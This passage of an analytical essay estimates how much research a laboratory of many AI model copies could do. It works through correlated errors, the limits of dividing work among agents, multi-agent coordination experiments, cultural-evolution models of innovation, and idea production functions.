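Suppose the laboratory spends half of its 420,000 work-years on separate tasks with reliable tests, and the other half on judgements that groups of 100 copies settle by vote. With a correlation of 0.3, each group is worth about 3.3 independent voters, so the second half counts as only about 7,000 work-years and the total falls to about 217,000. A group of ten copies would be worth 2.7 voters, so the laboratory could move the other 90 copies in each group to different work and lose very little.

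The same discount should apply to the humans in the comparison. Researchers read the same journals and learn from the same teachers, and the history of ulcer research shows that a whole field can make the same mistake. If the errors of 10,000 researchers had a correlation of 0.1, their votes on one question would count as about ten independent votes. The comparison therefore depends on how much more alike the copies' errors are than the people's, and none of these studies measured that for research decisions.

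Separate tasks can also fail together. If 1,000 projects rest on the same false assumption, each may pass its own tests until an experiment shows the assumption is wrong, and then all of them lose their value at once. Correcting only for average losses leaves out this risk, so an estimate of the laboratory's output needs a wider range as well as a lower midpoint.

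## Dividing one project among many copies

Copies working on a large project have to communicate because its parts must fit together, whereas copies that vote on a question or make repeated attempts at a proof can work independently. If 100,000 copies set out to write an operating system, each needs to know what the others' code will do, and some can't start until others finish. How far the laboratory can divide such a project depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence and how much the copies have to communicate.

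### Work that has to happen in sequence

Two steps have to happen in sequence when one needs the result of the other. For instance, nobody can analyse an experiment before it has run. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, shows how much this matters. Sotala applies it to computer processors, but it works for people and copies too. Suppose a project would take one worker a year, and n workers can share a fraction f of it equally. The sequential part still takes 1 − f years and the shared part takes f/n years, so the group finishes

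1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

times as fast as one worker alone.

| Share of the work that must happen in sequence | Speed-up with 10 workers | With 100 | With 100,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 990 | 1,000 |

If 10% of a project must be done in sequence, no number of workers can finish it more than ten times as fast as one worker. A project of 20,000 hours, or ten work-years, would have 2,000 hours of sequential work. All 100,000 copies together would still need 83 days of continuous running at human speed to finish it. The 800 faster copies from the earlier example, each thinking at 25 times human speed, would need about three and a half days.

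Amdahl's law limits how soon one project can finish, but not how much the laboratory can do in total. Suppose the laboratory puts ten copies on each of 10,000 projects, and a tenth of each project is sequential. If nine copies wait while the tenth does the sequential part, the laboratory uses only 53% of its copies' time. It can recover most of the rest by giving the waiting copies other work. Sotala also cites John Gustafson's 1988 observation that, in practice, the part of a problem that workers can share grows with the problem's size, while the sequential part stays about the same. Extra workers may therefore allow a more ambitious project even when they can't finish a small one any sooner.

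Planning can make a project less sequential. Two groups can write two halves of a program at the same time if they first agree exactly what data one half will pass to the other. But reaching that agreement is a sequential step, and if it turns out to be wrong, both groups may have to start again.

### The number of possible conversations

Amdahl's law leaves out the cost of communication. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, described this cost in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Each of n workers can talk to n − 1 others, so there are

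n(n − 1)/2

possible channels of communication, where dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. Ten workers have 45 possible channels, 100 have 4,950, and 100,000 have about 5 billion. New workers also take up the time of experienced ones, who have to explain the project to them. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

Organisations avoid most of these channels by using a hierarchy. If every manager directs ten people, 100,000 workers need 11,111 managers in five levels, but only about 111,000 channels. But a message between two workers in different branches may pass through nine managers, each of whom may shorten it or get it slightly wrong.

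### Why copies might coordinate better than people

Human organisations are hard to run partly because people have their own interests. Sotala draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who showed that members of a large group have a reason to leave shared work to others, because each person's contribution makes so little difference. Copies without any self-interest would have no such reason, so nobody would need to spend effort making them contribute.

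Shulman's 2010 paper describes "superorganisms", groups of related emulated brains, or uploads, whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group. An upload might accept deletion, for example, as long as other copies of it survive. Sotala notes, however, that uploads might cooperate no better than people do today, in which case having a great many of them could be a disadvantage.

Copies may also understand one another more easily. People often misunderstand each other because they attach different concepts to the same words, while copies of one model start with the same concepts. Copies can also exchange long documents much faster than people can read them.

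Genewein and colleagues argue that slow communication forces human organisations into deep hierarchies, and that an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee. A manager could easily instruct all 100,000 copies, since they can read the same message at once, but reading their reports would be harder. If each copy sent back only 100 tokens, or about 75 words, the manager would receive 10 million tokens, ten times what fits in a context window of one million.

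One solution is to copy the manager as well. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel imagines an AI chief executive with copies throughout the company that send their experience back to a central version. The company would still have a hierarchy, but its middle managers would start with the same knowledge and judgement as the chief executive, which human deputies rarely do.

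A laboratory could also do without a central manager. Genewein and colleagues discuss markets in which agents use prices and auctions to decide who does what, and cite *Economy of minds* (2026) by Qi and colleagues as an example. A copy with spare time could bid for a task, so no manager would have to keep track of which copies were free. Agents may also coordinate without anyone asking them to, as many of OpenAI's did in a July 2026 incident that METR later investigated.

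### Why identical copies might coordinate worse

A human team gains from specialisation because a chemist and a statistician know different things. Copies of one model all know the same things, at least until they start reading different material. Genewein and colleagues say specialisation in today's groups of agents is often superficial, because it consists of giving the same general model different instructions. They think these groups often gain from working in parallel rather than from specialising, and they see arguments both for and against this continuing. Lacking specialists also has an advantage, because a copy that knows both chemistry and statistics can do both parts of a job without having to explain anything to a colleague.

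Copies can also come to disagree even though their weights are identical, because each acts on its own instructions and on what it has read. If one copy is told to make a program faster and another to make it simpler, they may keep undoing each other's changes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) quotes an estimate that after ten interactions, agents' understanding of their shared situation overlaps by only 34%.

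Fast communication can also do harm. Singer and Garzino Demo cite simulations in which closely connected groups with similar methods give too much weight to the first promising results and settle on an answer before properly testing the alternatives. They favour dividing researchers into partly independent clusters. A laboratory may therefore want to limit what its copies share until they have chosen a design, then let them share everything while they build it.

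### Which tasks gained and which lost

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of task. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and every team consisted of copies of the same model. Teams and single agents had the same tools, the same instructions and similar limits on total computation. The researchers organised the teams in four ways:

- In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers together without checking them.
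- In a centralised team, one agent gave out the work and reviewed the results.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents discussed the task with one another.
- In a hybrid team, a coordinator directed the work but agents could also contact one another.

The table compares each team's success rate with the single agent's. A change of +81% means the rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best reported team | Worst reported team |
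|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81%, centralised | +57%, independent |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9%, decentralised | −35%, independent |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6%, decentralised | −11%, independent |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | +2%, independent | −19%, centralised |
| Fixing problems in real software | 52.2% | −2%, hybrid | −15%, independent |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39%, hybrid | −70%, independent |

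On average, using a team made almost no difference (−0.3%). The large gain in financial analysis came from questions whose parts agents could study separately. One agent read regulatory news, another read company filings and a third looked at the effects on operations, while a coordinator combined the findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and didn't search widely enough.

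The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the one before. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another handle the inventory and a third build the wall. Only the third job was necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks, because there was less to gain and coordination still added overhead. This is only a rule of thumb, since decentralised teams improved on a single agent's 62.9% success rate in office work. The full formula explained about 37% of the variation in results it hadn't seen before. A simpler version, based on the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36%, so measuring how the agents coordinated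 improved the predictions very little.

The researchers estimated that teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. Coordination required these extra tokens even though every team consisted of copies of one model with the same weights.

The study also reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold and centralised teams 4.4-fold. These figures estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. Teams failed on only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did. Error amplification did not help to predict performance once the analysis controlled for other measures of coordination.

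The experiment's largest teams had only four agents, so it provides little evidence about teams of thousands. It used only 20 problems for software repair and 20 for the command line, so a 2% difference on either set could easily be due to chance. The independent teams had no verifier, so their poor results aren't evidence against making many attempts and testing each one. And because the limit on computation was about the same for one agent as for a team, the study measured how well teams did rather than how much time they saved. A laboratory might accept using six times as much computation to finish sooner.

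*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues, sorts failures into 14 types in three groups: unclear tasks or roles, agents that misunderstand or ignore one another, and poor checking of the results. Typical examples are repeating a finished step or stopping before the task is complete. People who classified the failures separately agreed closely, with a score of 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

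Later work has begun to look at larger teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents that developed web applications together. Tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight and rose again in larger teams. A smaller team may still use fewer tokens in total, and a larger one may finish sooner, so eight isn't necessarily the best size. This trade-off between time and tokens depends on how well the task divides and how the agents are organised. Genewein and colleagues cite several studies on it, including Toby Ord's *Swarm scaling* (2026).

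### Two large software projects

Agents have already divided much larger projects than these. Bun runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how AI agents translated it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. They translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, using about 50 workflows supervised by one engineer. Genewein and colleagues count the translation among projects that are expensive today but might eventually cost almost anyone only a few dollars.

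Translating code suits this kind of division unusually well. The old code defines what each part does and how the parts connect, so many agents can work at once without making new design decisions. Developers can also run the same tests on the old and new versions. The human contribution therefore included the years people had spent designing Bun as well as one engineer's 11 days.

In the second project, agents had to make more of the design decisions themselves. Cursor, which makes programming tools, asked groups of agents to build a new version of SQLite, a widely used database program. Wilson Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that they worked from the 835-page manual without access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Planner agents divided the goal into smaller and smaller pieces, and worker agents wrote the code. Cursor then graded the results on millions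 of database queries with known answers, without telling the agents about this test.

Cursor tried four combinations of models with both an old and a new system for organising the agents. After four hours, the new system's versions passed between 73% and 85% of the test, and all four later reached 100%. The old system's scores ranged from 11% to 77%. Lin reports these figures for the model Grok 4.5, which did both the planning and the work:

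| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Saved changes in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 970 |
| Conflicts between changes | Over 70,000, before Cursor paused the run | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54, including three for the same database language | 9 |

Much of the old system's activity was agents getting in one another's way. Conflicts fell partly because the new system made about 70 times fewer changes, so the number of conflicts per change fell much less than the total.

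Cursor reduced the waste by changing how the agents shared work. Planners made the main design decisions themselves and recorded them in shared documents. When two workers changed the same file, a third agent with no stake in either version combined their changes. Workers could report files that had grown too large, and another agent would split them up. Because planners never had to read detailed code and workers never had to keep track of the whole project, each agent's context stayed short. Lin suspects that this, rather than working in parallel, was the main reason dividing the work helped.

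The cost depended on which models did the work. Using GPT-5.5 for everything cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. Using Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as the worker cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. If a few difficult decisions can guide a large amount of routine work, a laboratory could use its best model for those decisions and cheaper models for the rest, instead of running its best model 100,000 times.

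People had spent months improving the system beforehand, and they reviewed the code and the agents' behaviour after each run. Lin doesn't estimate how long human engineers would have taken, so the test doesn't show how many researchers the agents were equivalent to. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, a set of notes on the experiment, adds that Cursor was testing its own product on a single task, and that SQLite has an unusually good test suite. SQLite's code is also public, so the models had probably seen it in training. Cursor's earlier attempt to build a web browser produced a working demonstration but fell far short of finished software.

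### Signs of a badly divided project

The SQLite runs suggest that one thing a laboratory should look for is duplicated work, such as three packages that do the same job. Duplication can remain even when the result is correct. With Claude Fable 5 as the planner, both systems eventually passed the whole test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

Another sign is a growing number of conflicting changes. In the old Grok run, conflicts accumulated faster and faster until Cursor paused the run. Adding more agents at that point would probably have made things worse, much as Brooks described for people.

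Errors that spread are harder to notice because the agents may all agree. If a planner misreads the manual, hundreds of workers can build on the mistake without producing a conflict. Cursor used several kinds of reviewer to catch such errors. Some saw everything a worker had done, others only its output, and others only the finished code. Lin reports that no one kind caught everything, that together they caught more, and that reviewing cost much less than the work.

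None of these tests measured how much useful work 100,000 copies would lose in these ways. The laboratory's copies run for the equivalent of 438,000 work-years each year. If they lost half of that, to take an illustrative figure, the remaining 219,000 would be about 22 times what the field's 10,000 human researchers do.

That half has to cover breakdowns, waiting and repeated judgements as well as coordination. In the earlier voting example, copies spent 210,000 of their 420,000 work-years on separate tasks, which counted in full. Groups of 100 copies spent the other 210,000 on votes, which counted as only about 7,000, so the total fell to about 217,000. If the laboratory worked that way and then lost half of the remainder to coordination, it would keep only about 11 times the human effort. Kim, Gu and colleagues' estimates of token use by small teams give a similarly wide range. Dividing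 the 438,000 work-years by 1.6 leaves 27 times the human effort, and dividing by 6.2 leaves 7 times.

As with shared mistakes, the discount for coordination should include only the time copies lose beyond what people lose, because a human work-year already includes meetings and repeated studies. If copies wasted the same share of their time as people do, the laboratory would need no such discount, and if they wasted less, its advantage could be greater than 44-fold.

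## From more research effort to more innovation

After losses to repeated mistakes and coordination, the laboratory's copies do between 7 and 44 times as much research as the field's 10,000 humans. But 44 times the effort won't necessarily make the field advance 44 times as fast. Anthropologists have studied how human populations gain and lose technology as they grow and shrink, and economists have an equation for calculating the rate of progress from research effort.

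### More people, more inventions

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer argued that larger populations make faster technological progress because they contain more potential inventors. One person's use of an invention doesn't stop others from using it, so everyone benefits. If each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on the size of the population, doubling the population doubles the rate of progress.

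For most of history, better technology also let more people survive, so population should have grown faster as it got larger. Kremer's figures fit this prediction from prehistory until the 1960s, when world population growth peaked at about 2% a year. After that, people had fewer children as they got richer.

Kremer also used a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated several human populations. By about 1500, the Old World had roughly 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03, the same order as their sizes. Nobody was left on tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania. But this compares only a few regions, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

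*Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) describes a similar feedback between population and technology. It adds that small populations can lose complex technology, either by chance or because people don't pass on all they know.

Kremer's simplest assumption is that each extra mind adds an independent chance of an invention. If that held for the laboratory, 44 times the effort would mean 44 times the progress, but it is doubtful for copies that tend to have the same ideas.

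### The collective brain

In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue that innovation comes more from groups of people learning from one another than from lone geniuses. They call such a group a collective brain. New ideas arise when people make lucky mistakes, improve on existing designs or combine ideas that had been separate. For example, at least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when some accidentally touched a hot stove, but he recognised the discovery's value because he already knew the rubber industry's problems.

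Their account has three main influences on the rate of innovation:

- **Sociality** is the number of people in a group and how well they are connected.
- **Transmission fidelity** is how accurately people learn what others know.
- **Transmission variance** is how much the results differ when people learn or try something. Most differences are mistakes, but people can copy the few that turn out well.

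The laboratory's copies are numerous, and they can exchange files without error. Their weakness is variety.

How much this matters depends on where large advances come from. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* attributes them mostly to luck and recombining existing ideas, and only rarely to reasoning about causes. If that is right, 100,000 copies that have read the same material may gain less from extra hours of thought than from different experiences. However, Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that their evidence on luck and recombination relies heavily on selected examples, because nobody has analysed a random set of inventions.

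### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned part of this argument into an equation. He wanted to explain why the people of Tasmania seemed to have lost valuable skills over about 8,000 years, after rising seas cut them off from Australia. The model works as follows:

1. Each member of a new generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the old one.
2. Copying is difficult, so a typical learner ends up less skilled than the person they copied, by an amount a.
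3. The learners' results vary, and b measures the spread. Among N learners, the best is on average b(0.577 + ln N) better than the typical one.
4. The next generation copies that best learner.

Combining the loss in step 2 with the gain in step 3 gives

change in skill per generation = −a + b(0.577 + ln N).

Here ln N is the natural logarithm of N, and it rises by about 2.3 whenever N grows tenfold. The constant 0.577 comes from the probability distribution that Henrich chose for the learners' results.

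The table uses made-up values of a and b to show how the model behaves.

| Group | N | Loss in copying (a) | Spread (b) | Change in skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small human population | 1,000 | 8 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Human field | 10,000 | 8 | 1 | +1.8 |
| Ten times as many humans | 100,000 | 8 | 1 | +4.1 |
| Copies with the same spread as humans | 100,000 | 0 | 1 | +12.1 |
| Copies with a tenth of the spread | 100,000 | 0 | 0.1 | +1.2 |
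| Copies with no spread | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these values, a population below about 1,700 loses skill, because even its best learner falls short of the previous best. Perfect copying removes this loss and helps more than having ten times as many people. But 100,000 copies with a tenth of the humans' spread improve more slowly than 10,000 humans.

In Henrich's model, imperfect learning lowers average skill but occasionally produces an improvement. Exact copying of software preserves skill but produces nothing new, so the laboratory has to create variety in other ways.

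Baldini (2013), in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, points out that Henrich's model lets each learner choose anyone in the population to copy. When Baldini limited learners to smaller networks, population size had little effect on average skill under a wide range of conditions. Network size and the rate of copying errors usually mattered more. For the laboratory, this means a copy benefits from colleagues' results only if it can find and use them.

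Population size matters more in other models. In *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, populations innovate separately and then combine their ideas when people migrate. The number of cultural traits grows as a power of population size, so a small change in population can have a disproportionate effect. Muthukrishna and Henrich also cite evidence that patents increase more than proportionally with a city's population. But cities attract inventors from elsewhere, so this doesn't show that adding people makes each person more inventive.

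### Evidence from islands

Kline and Boyd tested the link between population and technology in 2010 by comparing the fishing tools of ten societies in Oceania. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of tool, while Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. Hawaii therefore had about 250 times as many people as Malekula and five and a half times as many kinds of tool. Islands in closer contact with others also tended to have more kinds of tool than expected from their population alone.

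Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found a similar pattern among 40 groups of farmers and herders. Larger groups had more kinds of tool, and their tools were more complex.

Three years later, Collard helped write a strong critique of the theory. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Only two, one of Oceania and one of farmers and herders, supported the population effect. Four others linked complexity only to environmental risk. Neither supporting study accounted for specialisation. Larger societies have more specialists, who can master harder techniques because they practise fewer of them.

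Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that Tasmania is an example of the effect. Bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and these were easier to make than the baskets and seaworthy canoes they continued to make. Defenders of the theory reply that some of the negative studies counted people without measuring how much contact they had with other groups.

Another objection is that Henrich assumes everyone copies the most skilled person, whereas people in small societies learn many skills from their parents. When Vaesen and colleagues simulated learning only from parents, the link between population and skill disappeared. A further problem is that researchers define complexity in different ways. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) find in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* that, with one alternative definition, population size has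 an effect only under some conditions.

The objection about parents is much weaker for digital minds, because a laboratory can give its best result to every copy if it can reliably tell which result is best. But the evidence from human societies is mixed, which is a reason not to use toolkits to predict what 100,000 copies would achieve.

### When more contact reduces innovation

Experiments can separate the effect of contact from differences in climate or wealth. In a 2014 study by Muthukrishna and others, participants learned to edit an image and then passed instructions to the next group. Skill improved more from group to group when participants could learn from five predecessors than when they could learn from only one. In a second experiment, which began with experts, skill fell faster and further when learners had access to fewer people.

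More contact doesn't always help, however. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked people to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students worked in groups of six, and the best remedies required two separate intermediate discoveries. In some groups, members could see the results of everyone else in the group, while in others they could see only some members' results.

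ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports that 58% of participants in the partly connected groups produced the most complex remedies, compared with none in the fully connected groups. When everyone can copy the first success, they may all stop looking for the other discovery they need. Subgroups that work separately are more likely to make different discoveries, which they can then combine.

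The experiment had only 24 groups, and Derex and Boyd designed the task so that combining two lines of work would produce better results. On a problem with one obvious path, separation would mostly delay the spread of good ideas. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018), a later modelling study, found that an intermediate amount of separation produced the most cultural accumulation. Too little contact keeps people from combining their discoveries, while too much leaves them with fewer different discoveries to combine. This supports the earlier suggestion that a laboratory should limit what its copies share while they are still exploring.

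### The idea production function

Economists usually estimate progress from the amount of research effort, without modelling who learns from whom. An idea production function, in the form that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses, is

growth = α × S^λ × A^(−β).

- Growth is the proportional rate of technological progress, such as 1.25% a year.
- α is a constant that sets the overall scale.
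- S is research effort.
- A is the level of technology already reached. For a whole economy, economists usually measure it by productivity, or how much people produce from given amounts of labour and equipment.
- λ is the parallelisation exponent. At 1, doubling simultaneous effort doubles the rate of progress. At 0.75, doubling it raises the rate by only 68%.
- β is the fishing-out exponent. If it is above zero, the same effort brings slower growth as technology advances, because people tend to find the easiest ideas first.

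*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom and others, is the best-known evidence for fishing out. They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. That number has risen about 20-fold since 1930, while technological progress has not sped up. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip also takes more than 18 times as many researchers now as it did in the early 1970s.

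MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the economy as a whole. Both values come from Bloom and others, but λ = 0.75 is an assumption, and β depends on it. Effort and technology rose together over the past century, so it is hard to tell from the data how much of the fall in research productivity came from crowding and how much from ideas getting harder to find.

The data say more about the ratio of λ to β. When growth is steady, extra effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and

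growth = λ × growth in effort / β.

With effort rising 4% a year, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 give steady progress of 1.25% a year. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.2, or a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.6, would give the same rate. But the three pairs imply very different responses to a sudden increase in effort.

### What 44 times the effort would do

If the field follows the economy-wide equation, 44 times the effort makes it progress 44^0.75, or about 17, times as fast. This gain shrinks as technology advances. Once technology has doubled, fishing out multiplies the rate by 2^(−2.4), or 0.19, so progress is only about three times as fast as before the copies arrived. That doubling would take about eight years, compared with 55 at the ordinary rate.

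The table applies the same equation to the range of research effort estimated earlier. It assumes that effort jumps immediately and then stays constant, and that experiments and equipment keep up with the copies' thinking. An ordinary year is one with 1.25% progress.

| Effort, relative to the human field | Rate of progress at first | Rate once technology has doubled | Ordinary years of progress in the first decade |
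|---|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 4.3 times | 0.8 times | 28 |
| 11 times | 6 times | 1.1 times | 34 |
| 22 times | 10 times | 1.9 times | 47 |
| 44 times | 17 times | 3.2 times | 60 |

The highest effort in the table is more than six times the lowest, but it produces only about twice as much progress over the decade. Because of these diminishing returns, some of the uncertainty about copying and coordination matters less. With 44 times the effort, the second decade would bring only about 20 more ordinary years of progress, because each further advance would be harder.

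The choice of λ matters most at the beginning. If β changes in proportion to λ, the initial rate of progress is 7 times the ordinary rate when λ is 0.5 and 44 times when λ is 1. Over ten years, the difference is much smaller, at 42 ordinary years of progress compared with 73, because the field uses up its easier ideas sooner when λ is higher.

### Why λ might differ for copies

Earlier evidence reviewed by Jones and Williams suggests that λ is above 0.5. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) attribute around half of the apparent crowding effect to a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grows, because the most able people tend to enter research first. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that additional copies of a model would be just as able as the first, so λ should be closer to 1 for AI. Halving the gap between 0.75 and 1 gives a λ of about 0.88. With that value, 44 times the research effort would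 initially make innovation 27 times as fast.

Similarity between copies tends to have the opposite effect, because it makes them more likely to duplicate one another's work. None of this evidence shows which effect is larger.

The extra hours that copies work on nights and weekends should also be treated separately, because λ describes the effect of adding researchers who work at the same time. The laboratory's 44-fold increase in effort comes from ten times as many workers, each working about 4.4 times as many hours. If the longer hours have the same effect as a longer calendar year, with no extra crowding, the initial gain is 4.4 × 10^0.75, or about 25-fold instead of 17-fold.

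The same distinction affects the choice between many slow copies and fewer fast ones. Under Steinhardt's rule, discussed earlier, one copy running k² times as fast replaces k³ copies. If crowding reduces the benefit of extra copies but not of extra speed, this switch multiplies progress by k^(2 − 3λ). With λ at 0.75, replacing 100,000 copies with 800 running 25 times as fast cuts total work by four fifths but progress by only about a third. If λ is below two thirds, the laboratory would make faster progress with the fewer, faster copies.

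An estimate can also deduct duplicated research twice. λ already reflects duplication, so somebody who subtracts all duplicate work and then uses a λ of 0.75 may be making the same deduction again. A λ nearer 1 is more appropriate after a full deduction.

### Sudden arrivals of human researchers

No field has ever suddenly had 44 times as much research effort, but migration offers smaller tests. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite two studies as suggestive evidence that more researchers produce more research.

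Moser, Voena and Waldinger studied Jewish chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States and found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés brought knowledge that many Americans lacked, so the gain came from new expertise as well as extra labour.

Borjas and Doran studied American mathematics after many Soviet mathematicians arrived in the early 1990s. Americans whose work overlapped with the newcomers' published less, and some moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' work made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output rose greatly. This probably reflects competition for jobs and journal space, which copies wouldn't need in the same way. Even so, adding able researchers to a field may displace others if institutions don't grow too.

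### One field is not the whole economy

The table for the laboratory uses a β estimated for the whole economy, and the right value for one field may be very different. For transistors per chip, Bloom and others estimate a β of about 0.2, with λ at 1, compared with 3.1 for the economy. The number of transistors doubled about every two years, while productivity takes decades to double, so each chip doubling is a much smaller step in difficulty, and the lower β doesn't mean chip research is easy. Anyone using the equation for a particular field has to measure technology in the same units used to estimate β.

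The effect of extra research effort also depends on the size of the field. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the world has roughly ten million researchers. The laboratory's 438,000 work-years are 44 times the effort of its own field but only about 4% of the world's. Spread across all research, they would raise the overall rate of technological progress by about 3%. We can therefore infer little about how fast the world would change from an estimated 17-fold acceleration in one field alone.

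### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a claim about the whole economy. They think that once AI systems match human research effort, the world will probably make a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. By a century's worth, they mean the progress that a hundred years would bring if human research effort kept growing 4% a year. They calculate that this would take about 600 times today's research effort:

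1. At the ordinary pace, technology improves by 1.25% a year. Fitting a century into a decade requires 12.5%.
2. With λ at 0.75, raising the rate tenfold immediately takes 10^(1/0.75) times the effort, or about 21.5 times.
3. Ideas then become harder to find ten times as quickly. To keep up, effort must grow 40% a year instead of 4%, which comes to about 29-fold over ten years.
4. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives roughly 620.

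The calculation compounds the 40% growth once a year. If effort grows continuously, the third step requires 55-fold growth and the total increase is about 1,200-fold. Without the initial jump, effort has to rise further, because progress starts slowly and has to catch up. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the necessary growth at around 100% a year, or roughly 1,000-fold over the decade. Solving the equation with continuous growth gives about 120% a year, or 2,700-fold.

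These corrections hardly affect their argument, because they expect far more growth than this. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about 10 million-fold over the decade. They calculate that technology would improve 50-fold as a result, equivalent to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. Assuming continuous growth lowers that to about 280 years. Their claim therefore depends much more on whether research effort can grow that much, and whether the equation still holds if it does, than on whether the correct figure is 600 or 2,700.

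For the laboratory's own field, 44 times the human effort is much less than required. If the number of copies at a fixed level of ability grew tenfold a year, as the better-supported estimates suggest, going from 44 to 620 times the human effort would take about fourteen months.

### If effort counts only logarithmically

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the main theoretical challenge to their claim in a footnote, where they credit the economist Phil Trammell with an alternative equation. If researchers first divide up the work that is easiest to do in parallel, then as their numbers grow, more of the remaining work has to be done in sequence. Eventually extra researchers have almost nothing useful to do.

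The alternative replaces the power of S with a logarithm and leaves out fishing out. If a small increase in effort has the same effect today as it does with λ at 0.75, then k times the effort multiplies the rate of progress by

1 + 0.75 × ln k.

The table compares this with the original equation before fishing out reduces the gain.

| Increase in research effort | Rate of progress with λ = 0.75 | Rate with the logarithmic equation |
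|---|---|---|
| 44-fold | 17 times | 3.8 times |
| 620-fold | 124 times | 5.8 times |
| 10 million-fold | About 180,000 times | 13 times |

Under the logarithmic equation, making progress ten times as fast takes about 160,000 times as much effort. The 10-million-fold increase in the conservative scenario still exceeds that, but MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially once fishing out is added back.

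The 13-fold rate also applies only at the end of the decade. If effort grows at a steady rate, the average over the ten years is about seven times the ordinary rate, which would bring 70 years of progress instead of a century. Any fishing out would reduce that figure further.

Ordinary history can't easily show which equation is right. When research effort rises by 4% in a year, both equations predict that progress will speed up by about 3%, before accounting for fishing out. Over longer periods the predictions diverge, but ideas also get harder to find, which can hide the difference.

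## Experiments, computing power and human decisions as limits

The 17-fold gain in the laboratory's field depends on experiments and equipment keeping up with the copies' thinking, and in many fields they could not. A chemist who thinks of 44 times as many reactions still has to run them, and each one takes as long as before. Without more equipment, most of the new ideas will have to wait to be tested.

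### Adding equipment and experiments to the equation

MacAskill and Moorhouse adjust for this in a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They divide research effort, S, into cognitive input C, which is thinking, and physical input P, which covers hands-on work and equipment:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3.

Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, but doubling only the thinking raises it by 62%. This figure uses an exponent of 0.7 for thinking, which comes from American data in which labour makes up about 70% of spending on research and development.

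The rest of the idea production function stays the same, including the parallelisation exponent λ of 0.75. If P is fixed, the rate of progress grows with C^(0.7 × 0.75), or C^0.525. With 44 times as much thinking, the laboratory's field initially moves about 7 times as fast as before, instead of 17 times. The first decade brings 39 ordinary years of progress instead of 60. At the low end of the earlier range, 7 times as much thinking makes progress only 2.8 times as fast.

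Buying more equipment increases the laboratory's gain, but much less than proportionally. Doubling P raises the gain from 7.3-fold to 8.5-fold, and a tenfold increase in P raises it to 12-fold. Getting back to 17-fold would take 44 times as much equipment and hands-on work.

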